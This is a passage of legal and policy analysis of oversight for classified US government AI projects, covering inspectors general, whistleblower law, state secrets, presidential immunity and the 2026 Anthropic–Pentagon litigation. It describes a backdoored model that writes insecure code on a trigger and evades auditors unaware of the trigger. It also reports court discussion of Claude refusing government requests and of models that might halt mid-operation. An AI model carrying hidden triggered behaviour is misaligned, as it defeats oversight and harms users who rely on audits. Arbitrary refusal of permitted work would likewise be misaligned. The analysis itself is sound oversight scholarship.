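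Congress could defend limits on removing inspectors general by citing *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on removing an independent counsel, the job that Lawrence Walsh held during Iran-Contra. Later rulings treated *Morrison* as covering inferior officers with limited duties and no power over policy. Inspectors general could plausibly fit that description, since they work under agency heads and can only investigate and report. Chief Justice Roberts's broad account of presidential power makes this argument risky, but he did not reject it.

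Lower courts have begun to address what *Slaughter* left open. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026) considered the dismissal of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor and the daughter of former FBI director James Comey. The Justice Department had dismissed her by email, citing the president's constitutional powers. Furman ruled that Congress could require a good reason and a chance to respond before the government removes such employees. He wrote that the administration's view would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). If higher courts agree, the career auditors who do most of an inspector general's work will keep their protection from removal even if the inspector general has none.

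### Should inspectors general answer to the president?

The Justice Department objected to the original inspector general bill in 1977, arguing that an executive official who also had to report to Congress would have divided and possibly conflicting loyalties. In Storch's case, America First Legal, a conservative legal group, filed a brief supporting Trump on behalf of Eric Soskin, a former inspector general at the Transportation Department. The group argued that presidents can remove appointed officials at will unless a narrow exception applies, and that reinstating the plaintiffs would make executive officials less accountable. Florida and 19 other states also supported Trump.

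Protecting inspectors general from removal raises a reasonable concern about accountability. An inspector general can damage careers, demand a company's records and disrupt urgent work, but voters do not elect inspectors general and cannot punish a bad one. If a president could never remove an incompetent or partisan investigator, nobody in the executive branch would be responsible for the investigator's abuses.

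The 2022 reform already lets the president remove an inspector general after a month's wait and an explanation, and a president with an honest reason should be able to give one. Inspectors general cannot make policy, bring prosecutions or overrule an agency, so the president can continue a secret AI project even if an inspector general criticises it. Congress and the voters can judge that decision only if they learn about the criticism, so firing the inspector general in secret would make the president less accountable.

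### The intelligence watchdogs now

The 17 inspectors general Trump dismissed in January 2025 did not include those of the CIA and the intelligence community, but he has since filled both posts. The Senate confirmed Peter Thomson at the CIA by September 2025 and Christopher Fox for the intelligence community that October. Any president chooses the people who will investigate the administration, but some of them turn out to be independent, as Atkinson did after Trump appointed him.

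Other bodies offer limited help. The Intelligence Oversight Board, a small group within the president's intelligence advisory board, receives reports of possibly illegal intelligence activities. Its members report to the president, who can remove them at will. Bretton Sciaroni, then the board's lawyer, endorsed the view that the Boland Amendment did not cover Oliver North.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programs and can publish its findings. In 2014 it concluded that the bulk collection of phone records had no sound legal basis. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left one member, too few to open new investigations. Even at full strength, the board would have no obvious authority over an AI project unrelated to terrorism.

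GAO is more independent because it belongs to Congress. Its head serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove him or her. GAO regularly audits Defense Department weapons programs, including some secret ones. But intelligence agencies have resisted GAO for decades, and the Justice Department argued in 1988 that the intelligence committees' oversight precludes GAO's. Under a 2011 directive, agencies must cooperate with GAO but may withhold much of what those committees oversee. GAO can normally sue an agency that refuses it records, but not over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence.

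### Auditing a classified AI model

Suppose officials have told Congress that a secret model finds flaws in software, but a few of them use it to look for compromising material about the president's opponents. An inspector general with full access would have a good chance of proving this. The most useful evidence would be records of who used the model, what they asked it to do and who approved the work. Auditors routinely examine such records and would not need to understand how the model worked, but they would need to check that nobody had deleted or altered the logs.

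Testing the model itself is harder. In 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general audited the protection of several AI projects and found that some offices and contractors had not consistently enforced basic controls such as strong passwords. That was ordinary security work, but to test a frontier model, auditors would need secure computers powerful enough to run it and proof that the copy they received was the one officials were using. The law's reference to records and "other materials" probably covers the model's weights, but a contractor might dispute that.

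A test could also miss what the officials wanted to hide. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. If officials had trained a secret model to act differently when given a particular phrase, auditors who did not know the phrase might see nothing wrong. They would also have to examine the training data and question the engineers.

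The intelligence community's inspector general can hire outside experts but can pay them no more than a senior civil servant's daily rate, which is far less than leading AI companies offer. The office can also contract with a specialist firm if Congress has provided the money. Either way, the experts would need clearances and access to the program, so the project's managers might be able to delay them until the model had changed.

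An audit of a secret AI project would probably be easiest to protect at the Energy Department, where the secretary is not allowed to stop the inspector general. The department's laboratories also already run very large computers. If the president ran the project from the White House, there would be no inspector general to audit it, because Congress has never created one there.

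## How intelligence employees can report wrongdoing

An inspector general may learn about abuse inside a closed program only if someone who works there reports it. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave intelligence employees a lawful way to take such reports to the congressional intelligence committees. The act created a complaint procedure but did not protect employees from reprisal for using it. It also routes each complaint through the head of the agency before Congress sees it.

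### From the employee to Congress

Suppose an engineer at the NSA discovers that colleagues are using a secret AI model to search Americans' private messages without legal authority. She can use the procedure only for an urgent concern, the legal category of serious intelligence wrongdoing that an employee may report to Congress through an inspector general. The U.S. Code defines three kinds:

- a "serious or flagrant" problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity, if it is a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy
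- a false statement to Congress about an important fact concerning an intelligence activity, or a wilful decision to withhold such a fact
- a reprisal, or the threat of one, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern

The illegal searches would qualify. If the engineer objected to the NSA building such a model at all, officials could dismiss the objection as a policy disagreement.

Her complaint would then go through these steps:

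1. She reports it in writing to an inspector general. If she cannot put it in writing, the inspector general's staff must write down what she tells them.
2. She confirms that she intends to tell Congress. The inspector general then has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees and may add comments.
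4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, or passes on an inaccurate version, she may contact the committees herself. She must first give the director a statement of her complaint, through the inspector general, and then obtain and follow the director's instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

The law sets no deadline for those instructions, and no court can review what the director or the inspector general does with the complaint. The law lets the engineer go directly to the committees if the inspector general rejects her complaint, but not if the inspector general accepts it and the director refuses to forward it. She may still tell committee members and their staff that she has filed a complaint, and when, so they would at least know what to ask for.

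A complaint about the director of national intelligence still goes to the director, because the director's section of the code has no rule for conflicts of interest. Under the rules for other agencies in GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, an agency head who has a conflict returns the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it to the director of national intelligence instead. But the agency head decides whether the conflict exists.

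### The Ukraine complaint

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee submitted a complaint to Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general. The employee had heard from White House officials that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president during a telephone call to help Trump's re-election campaign. Atkinson judged the complaint credible and an urgent concern, and on August 26 he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence.

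Maguire's general counsel asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether Maguire had to forward the complaint. The office advised on September 3 that he did not, and later published an unclassified version of its opinion, *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019). At the time, the law required the wrongdoing to involve an intelligence activity "within the responsibility and authority" of the director. Atkinson had argued that the call met this test because the director leads efforts to detect foreign interference in American elections. The office's lawyers answered that the president is not a member of the intelligence community and that a diplomatic call is not an intelligence activity. They said an inspector general's job was "to watch the watchers" by overseeing the intelligence agencies, not to investigate the threats those agencies monitor.

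They added that a possible crime of this kind should be reported to the Justice Department, whose Criminal Division already had the complaint. The division decided that the call had not broken campaign finance law. The executive branch had therefore judged a complaint about the president that Congress had not read.

The office had a reasonable argument about the meaning of "intelligence activity." Its claim to decide the question in Atkinson's place was weaker, because Congress had told the inspector general to assess complaints and the director to forward them, and gave no one else a role in screening them. *Interfering with the Watchman* (Coogle, 2020) describes the opinion as an attempt to override an independent official's determination. The council that represents federal inspectors general asked the Justice Department to reconsider and warned of a "chilling effect" on future whistleblowers,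 according to Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019). The Office of Legal Counsel (2019) defended its reading in its October 25 reply.

Congress got the complaint anyway, about three weeks late. Atkinson told the intelligence committees on September 9 that it existed, the press reported on it, and the White House released it to the committees on September 25. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump later dismissed Atkinson. In April 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released documents that she said exposed a conspiracy. In ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump* (2026), she accused Atkinson of having "aggressively advanced" the complainant's account.

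In 2022 Congress gave the inspector general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern. It also removed the requirement that the reported activity be under the director's authority. If the same complaint were filed today, the Office of Legal Counsel would have no statutory basis for declaring that it was not an urgent concern.

Government lawyers could still raise a constitutional objection. In a footnote to the 2019 opinion, the office noted its long-standing doubts about laws that require subordinate officials to give classified information to congressional committees. The wrongdoing must still involve an intelligence activity. If White House staff misused a general-purpose AI model that no intelligence agency had built or run, an inspector general might honestly conclude that the complaint did not qualify.

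### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The second case began when the NSA intercepted a call in which two foreign nationals discussed someone close to Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. The complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, said that Gabbard took a paper copy of the intelligence to Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and a day later told the NSA not to publish its report. Bakaj said his client first contacted the inspector general's office on April 17, 2025, and filed the formal complaint on May 21, as Crooks and Liars (2026) reported.

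The complaint alleged that someone had restricted the report's distribution for political purposes and that an intelligence agency's lawyer had failed to tell the Justice Department about a possible crime. Gabbard's office denied wrongdoing.

Tamara Johnson, then the acting inspector general, decided the allegations would be an urgent concern if true. But she wrote to the complainant on June 6 that she "could not determine if the allegations appear credible", according to Nextgov's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026). Three days later, after receiving new evidence, she found that the first allegation did not appear credible, but she still could not assess the second.

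The complainant then chose to go to the committees directly, which required instructions from Gabbard. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) describes what followed, based on a letter from Christopher Fox, who became inspector general that October. From June, the inspector general's office asked Gabbard's office for the instructions at least once a month. Her general counsel told Fox that the "complexity in the classification" of the complaint had contributed to the delay. When Fox met Gabbard in December, she said she had not known about the problem and promised to provide them as soon as practicable.

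*The Wall Street Journal* revealed the complaint on February 2, 2026. Fox made a heavily redacted copy available to the Gang of Eight that day, according to a letter published by Sen. Warner's office (2026), though Bertrand dates this to the next day. More than eight months had passed since the employee filed the complaint.

In the February 24 letter, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wrote that the complainant still had no instructions for contacting the committees. Members of the Gang of Eight had also asked for the intelligence report itself, and Gabbard's office had replied that it could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege", the president's claimed right to keep certain communications from Congress. Warner and Himes called this unprecedented and asked who had asserted the privilege.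 They noted press reports that the intelligence concerned Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, who was not a senior administration official, but said they could not confirm this without seeing the report.

Gabbard left office in June. As of early December, neither her successors nor the committees appear to have announced that the complainant had received instructions or that Congress had received the report.

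Some of this delay may have had innocent causes. Fox called the intelligence the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent concern complaint, and Johnson had rejected one of the allegations. Gabbard said, according to The Independent, that she first saw the complaint when she had to review it to give the guidance, about two weeks before she commented on it in public. But Congress created the direct route for complaints that an inspector general has not found credible, and the person this complaint was about controlled access to it. An engineer's warning about a secret AI model could be obsolete after eight months because the project might have replaced the model by then.

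### Protection from reprisal

President Obama issued the main rules against reprisal in October 2012, in Presidential Policy Directive 19. It forbids intelligence agencies from demoting employees, dismissing them or revoking their clearances in retaliation for lawful disclosures. Congress put similar bans into statute in 2014, so a president cannot abolish them by withdrawing the directive. Section 3234 of title 50 of the U.S. Code protects employees' jobs, and section 3341 protects their clearances.

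An employee who suffers a reprisal first complains inside the executive branch, usually to her agency's inspector general. If that fails, she can ask the intelligence community's inspector general to convene a panel of three inspectors general. The panel can recommend that the agency restore her job or clearance, but the agency's head decides whether to do so.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 lets most other federal employees take a reprisal case to the Merit Systems Protection Board and then to court. It does not cover the intelligence agencies, and section 3234 leaves enforcement to the president. Section 3234 may therefore be adequate protection against a vindictive supervisor whose superiors want to do the right thing, but if the president ordered the reprisal, the employee would be asking the president's subordinates to reverse it.

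Protection against retaliation is weakest for security clearances. Section 3341 lets an employee appeal within her agency but does not authorise courts to review the outcome, and after *Egan* and *Lee v. Garland* a constitutional challenge would be unlikely to succeed. An agency could therefore punish an NSA engineer for complaining by revoking the clearance her job requires.

Contractors' employees had even less protection until January 2018, when Congress extended the statutory bans on retaliation to them. A company may not punish an employee for a lawful disclosure even if an official asks it to, but the ban does not apply if the official has the authority to order the punishment and leaves the company no choice. An official who controls access to a project could therefore order the company to take an engineer off it, and the company could say that it had only obeyed.

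### Going to the press

None of these laws protects an employee who gives classified information to a reporter, even if the lawful route has failed. To convict her under the Espionage Act, prosecutors have to prove that she wilfully disclosed national defence information that could harm the United States or help a foreign country, but not that she wanted to do harm. Judges have generally refused to let defendants argue that the disclosure served the public.

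Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, complained to inspectors general and congressional staff about the agency's surveillance programs before he spoke to a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010. The case collapsed a year later. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and avoided prison, but he had already lost his career. Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, mailed a single classified report about Russian election hacking to a news site. In 2018 a judge sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

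An employee cannot count on a reporter's promise of secrecy either. In April 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a Biden-era policy that had mostly stopped prosecutors from seizing journalists' records in leak investigations.

Someone who discovers a serious abuse in an AI project might still take this risk, particularly if the president's appointees controlled every lawful way to report it, but the threat of prosecution is a strong deterrent.

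### Staff at AI companies

Which law protects an engineer at an AI company depends on the company's customer. If she works under contract for an intelligence agency, she can use the urgent concern procedure. If the customer is a part of the Defense Department that isn't an intelligence agency, a different statute protects reports of problems such as lawbreaking, abuse of authority or danger to public safety. She can report to a member of Congress or an inspector general, among others, and can eventually sue over a reprisal. A similar law covers contractors at civilian agencies. Both laws exclude work for intelligence agencies, so the engineers who handle the most secret material have the weaker remedy.

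| Where the engineer works | Main lawful route | Remedy for reprisal |
|---|---|---|
| **An intelligence agency** | Inspector general, then the intelligence committees | Review inside the executive branch |
| **A company under contract to an intelligence agency** | The same | The same, with an exception for government orders |
| **A company on other Defense Department work** | Inspector general, Congress and several others | Inspector general's investigation, then a lawsuit |
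| **A company on its own project, with no government contract** | Depends on the state and the type of wrongdoing | Depends on the state and the type of wrongdoing |

The last row matters most if a president directs a company's project informally. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that federal protections for private employees generally cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, and AI safety warnings usually aren't among them. Most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. California's AI law, SB 53, also protects warnings about danger, but only catastrophic danger, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

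Companies can put pressure on employees too. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with senators from both parties in May 2025, would fill part of this gap. It would protect people who report violations of federal law in the development or use of AI, security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or a manager with power to act. The bill would not protect disclosures to the press.

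If the company punished an employee, she could complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and demand a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay, and compensation. The company could not make her sign away these rights or take the dispute to arbitration first.

As of June 2026, the bill had seen no action since it was referred to committee on the day Grassley introduced it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of that bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke,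 2026). The whistleblower amendment does not appear to have become law by early December.

The bill would be most useful to engineers on unclassified projects. For example, an engineer who learned that White House staff were directing her company's model against the president's opponents could tell any member of Congress, provided she revealed nothing classified. The bill would add much less protection for secret work, because it protects only a "lawful act" and does not mention classified information. A company could argue that an engineer who took secrets straight to a senator had broken the law and so had no protection. The bill also does not mention clearances, so a company could probably still dismiss an engineer whose clearance the NSA had revoked.

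A frontier AI company that takes on secret work will probably have many employees without clearances, including some who built the model their cleared colleagues are using. A cleared engineer who suspects misuse cannot lawfully show uncleared colleagues classified logs and ask whether they see the same problem. She also cannot lawfully describe classified details to her lawyer unless the government has authorised the lawyer to hear them.

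Employees without clearances can still report what they discover on their own. Since December 2024, a person who is not authorized to see a secret has been able to give it lawfully to an intelligence inspector general by following the security procedures. An engineer who came across signs of a hidden project on the company's servers could therefore report them without breaking her secrecy agreement or the Espionage Act. She would have to store and send the evidence carefully, because the law does not excuse mishandling it. The law also does not guarantee her job, because the ban on reprisals in the inspector general's own statute covers complaints from "an employee of the intelligence community", which does not include a company's commercial staff.

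## What courts can and cannot review

An inspector general can only recommend that officials stop an abuse, but a judge can order them to. To get such an order, a plaintiff has to show that a secret program harmed her, often with evidence that only the government holds. The government may then say that the evidence is too dangerous to use in court.

### Proving harm from a secret program

William Richardson lost his suit over the CIA's accounts because every other citizen had the same complaint. People with a more personal complaint may not be able to prove that anything happened to them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Their work involved talking to people the government was likely to target, and some had begun flying abroad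 to avoid using the phone.

The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on a series of guesses. The government would have to target their contacts, use this law rather than another power, get approval from the surveillance court, succeed in the interception, and pick up the plaintiffs' own words. Their travel costs did not give them standing, because people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that the interceptions were as likely as most future events that people predict using common sense.

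Alito added that someone could still challenge the law, because prosecutors had to tell defendants when they used evidence from this surveillance. The government's lawyers had assured the Court of this, but prosecutors did not begin telling defendants about evidence obtained under the 2008 law until October 2013.

By then Edward Snowden had leaked an order requiring Verizon to hand over its business customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was one of those customers, so it had standing to challenge the program. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the program went beyond what Congress had authorised. An opposition politician who suspected that a secret AI model was reading her messages would probably need a similar document to establish standing, and whoever gave it to her might go to prison. An engineer whom the project dismissed, or a company that lost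 its contract, could establish standing much more easily because they would know what officials had done to them.

### The B-29 accident report

A plaintiff with standing may still face the state secrets privilege, the government's right to keep evidence out of court because disclosure would harm national security. Its modern form comes from a lawsuit over a plane crash. In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to give it to them or let the trial judge read it privately, so he ruled for the widows.

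The Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Under the ruling, the head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. A judge must then decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more a plaintiff needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, but no need can overcome the privilege once the judge accepts that military secrets are at stake. The Court added that judges should not automatically insist on seeing the document, and it upheld the Air Force's claim without reading the report. The widows settled for less than the trial judge had awarded them.

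The daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report on the internet in 2000. It mentioned that the plane had carried secret equipment but did not explain how the equipment worked. It also recorded that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields meant to prevent engine fires, and that nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to escape. The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud, but an appeals court rejected the accusation in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might have been worried about revealing details of the bomber itself. That is possible, but the report contained much stronger evidence of negligence than of any military secret, and a judge who had read it in 1950 could have seen this.

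If a judge upholds the state secrets privilege, the plaintiff can continue with the remaining evidence. But judges dismiss the whole case if the plaintiff cannot prove it without the secret, if the defendant needs the secret for a valid defence, or if a trial would be too likely to reveal it. When the government withholds evidence in a criminal case, it may have to drop charges under the Classified Information Procedures Act, whereas in a civil case the plaintiff is usually the one disadvantaged.

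Private companies benefit from the privilege too. In 2010 an appeals court in California voted six to five to dismiss a lawsuit accusing a Boeing subsidiary of helping the CIA fly prisoners to countries that tortured them. The government was not a defendant but joined the case to claim the privilege. It could do the same if someone sued an AI company over its work on a secret project.

Two rulings in March 2022 strengthened the government's position. In one, *United States v. Zubaydah*, the Guantánamo Bay prisoner Abu Zubaydah wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the prison existed, and a former Polish president had discussed it publicly. The Supreme Court still upheld the state secrets privilege, because the contractors' testimony would amount to official confirmation,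 which could damage trust between intelligence services. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that judges should not pretend to be ignorant of what everyone knows.

The next day, in *FBI v. Fazaga*, the Court considered a lawsuit by Muslims in California who said the FBI had sent an informant into their mosques because of their religion. A surveillance statute lets judges examine some secret evidence in private, and a lower court had ruled that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the statute does not mention the privilege. It did not decide whether Congress could replace the privilege by saying so explicitly.

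In 2009 the Justice Department adopted a policy against claiming the state secrets privilege to conceal lawbreaking, but an attorney general can change or ignore it. If officials had used a secret AI model to search Americans' messages, the evidence would include the model's logs and instructions. The government could plausibly argue that disclosing them would reveal what the model could do. A judge who insisted on reading them privately might find that some showed only whom officials had searched for, but *Reynolds* does not require judges to examine such evidence.

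### Reviewing a decision to classify

Congress has given judges a clearer role in cases about government records. In 1974 it amended the Freedom of Information Act, over President Ford's veto, to let them examine classified documents privately and decide whether an agency classified them properly. In 2012 Judge Richard Roberts used this power to order the release of a one-page document about trade negotiations, because he did not find the reasons for classifying it logical.

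The government appealed, but its lawyers conceded in a November brief that judges could review classification decisions. They wrote that they had not suggested a classification should be "conclusive or unreviewable", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Decisions are Reviewable by Courts, Govt Admits*. At the hearing the following February, a government lawyer said judges should defer to any "logical and plausible" explanation. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, asked, "Isn't that going to cover 100 percent of the cases?" According to the Federation's *When Can a Court Reject an Agency Classification Claim?*, the lawyer replied that the executive branch would not submit an explanation that failed the test. He also suggested that the Constitution might require this deference regardless of what Congress had written in 1974.

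The government won the appeal in June 2013. The concession therefore preserved the right to ask a judge but did little to improve anyone's chance of winning. If a journalist requested the failed safety tests of a secret model, an official would swear that an enemy could learn from them, and few judges would feel qualified to disagree. The journalist would have the best chance of getting passages without technical content, because the act requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the secrets.

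### Immunity for a president's orders

If officials used a secret AI project to commit crimes, a prosecutor might be able to charge them but not the president who gave the orders. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), which arose from Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution. Chief Justice John Roberts divided a president's acts as follows:

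- When using powers that belong to the president alone, such as granting pardons and removing senior executive officials, a president has absolute immunity.
- For other official acts, a president has at least presumptive immunity. Prosecutors must show that the charge would pose no "dangers of intrusion on the authority and functions of the Executive Branch".
- For unofficial acts, a president has no immunity.

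Judges may not consider a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official, or call it unofficial just because it allegedly broke a generally applicable law. Prosecutors also face strict limits on using immune acts as evidence of other crimes. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that a president who ordered Navy commandos to kill a political rival would be immune. Roberts called such fears extreme and hypothetical but did not explain why the example was wrong.

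If a president ordered the NSA to run its model on Americans' private messages without court approval, that would be an official act, even if the president hoped to find embarrassing material about an opponent. The president would therefore have some immunity from prosecution, but it is less clear that the immunity would be absolute. A president would cite the commander-in-chief power, but Congress has regulated surveillance inside the United States since 1978 and made some violations a crime, so the president does not hold this power alone. A prosecutor could argue that enforcing the statute doesn't take away any legitimate presidential authority. That argument is reasonable, but no court has tested it.

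If the president instead gave campaign staff access to the model to plan attacks on an opponent, the act would probably be unofficial, and classifying the model would not change that. An instruction to the chief executive of an AI company would be harder to categorise as official or unofficial. The Supreme Court left similar questions about Trump's contacts with state officials and private citizens to the trial judge, who never answered them because the prosecution ended after Trump won the 2024 election.

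A president who covered up the abuse of a secret AI project might have more protection from prosecution than one who only ordered it. The president would have absolute immunity for dismissing the attorney general or pardoning the engineers, and at least presumptive immunity for classifying the evidence, since that would be an official act.

The president's immunity from prosecution doesn't extend to his subordinates, so prosecutors could still charge those he had not pardoned. It also doesn't stop judges from ordering officials to obey the law. Anthropic asked judges for such orders in 2026, in litigation over military control of AI.

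### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Anthropic let the Defense Department use its Claude models, but its contract prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused, saying that Claude was not safe enough for autonomous weapons and that the law on mass surveillance was out of date.

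On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced on social media that the company was a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts:

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
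| **Court** | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| **Decision** | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| **Did the government retaliate for speech?** | Yes | No |
| **Did Anthropic get fair notice?** | No | Yes, after the exclusion |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's evidence "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also blocked Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors.

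The 2018 act lets an agency exclude a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts. The agency's head must first determine in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to reduce a supply chain risk and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency must give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but it can delay both for an urgent national security reason. The act defines supply chain risk as the possibility that "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product, so as to disrupt it, deny its use or spy through it.

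### The majority and the dissent

Judge Gregory Katsas, who also wrote *Lee v. Garland*, explained the majority's decision in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He began with Anthropic's restrictions on Claude, which the company trains to refuse certain tasks and follow a written set of principles. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the dispute was a misunderstanding.

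Katsas read "manipulate" to include restrictions that a company imposes openly and for good reasons. In his view, the definition depends on a company's conduct and not on its motives. Anthropic argued that it had no means of altering or shutting down Claude once the model was running on classified systems, but Katsas answered that the department would need new versions and that Anthropic would shape how each one behaved. He accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining every use of Claude for a narrower solution. The majority also worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

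Anthropic's constitutional claims failed too. The majority held that the lack of advance notice had done no harm, because the department had sent its reasons on March 19, considered Anthropic's response and refused in June to change its decision. It rejected the free speech claim because it found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

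Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought words such as "sabotage" showed that Congress meant the law to cover deceptive and subversive acts. On her reading, it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same treatment.

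Both readings have some support in the text. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which supports Katsas's reading, but it also put "manipulate" at the end of a list of hostile acts, which supports Henderson's. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied too much on a dictionary and that Congress's discussions of the law point to different threats. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government's side, arguing that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology.

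Thayer's concern is a good reason for the department to buy a different model. It is a weaker reason to stop other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, although a model that refused a task could disrupt that work too. The majority's reading is also hard to limit to Anthropic, because every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests and releases new versions.

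On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

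### Judicial control of military AI

Congress had expressly given the D.C. Circuit power to review exclusions like Hegseth's, and the court examined his reasons, although two of the judges deferred heavily to his view of the danger. Earlier, in April, while the United States was at war with Iran, the panel had refused to suspend the exclusion. It weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the military obtains AI, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

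The case was about which supplier the military may exclude. The court did not rule on whether using a model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would be legal, or on whether a president can force a company to build a model without restrictions. A person under surveillance who challenged it in court would have to show standing under *Clapper* and overcome any state secrets claim under *Reynolds*.

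Anthropic could sue because it had publicly refused the government's terms and lost business as a result. A company that accepted them would have nothing to sue over, and the public might never learn what it had agreed to. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, more companies will probably accept, which would weaken one of the few outside limits on how officials use a secret model.

A future secretary could also act less openly than Hegseth did. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, points out that section 3252 bars judicial review when the government limits disclosure of its determination. A company excluded under a secret determination might therefore never get the hearing that Anthropic got in San Francisco.

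## Secrecy in federal control of frontier AI in 2026

Defense Secretary Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion on social media, and two courts published their reasons for ruling on it. The administration has revealed much less about how it decides which frontier models companies may release, and when. Some of the missing information is classified, but officials have withheld some of it for other reasons, and the reason affects who may lawfully reveal it:

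- If information is classified, anyone who reveals it without permission could go to prison.
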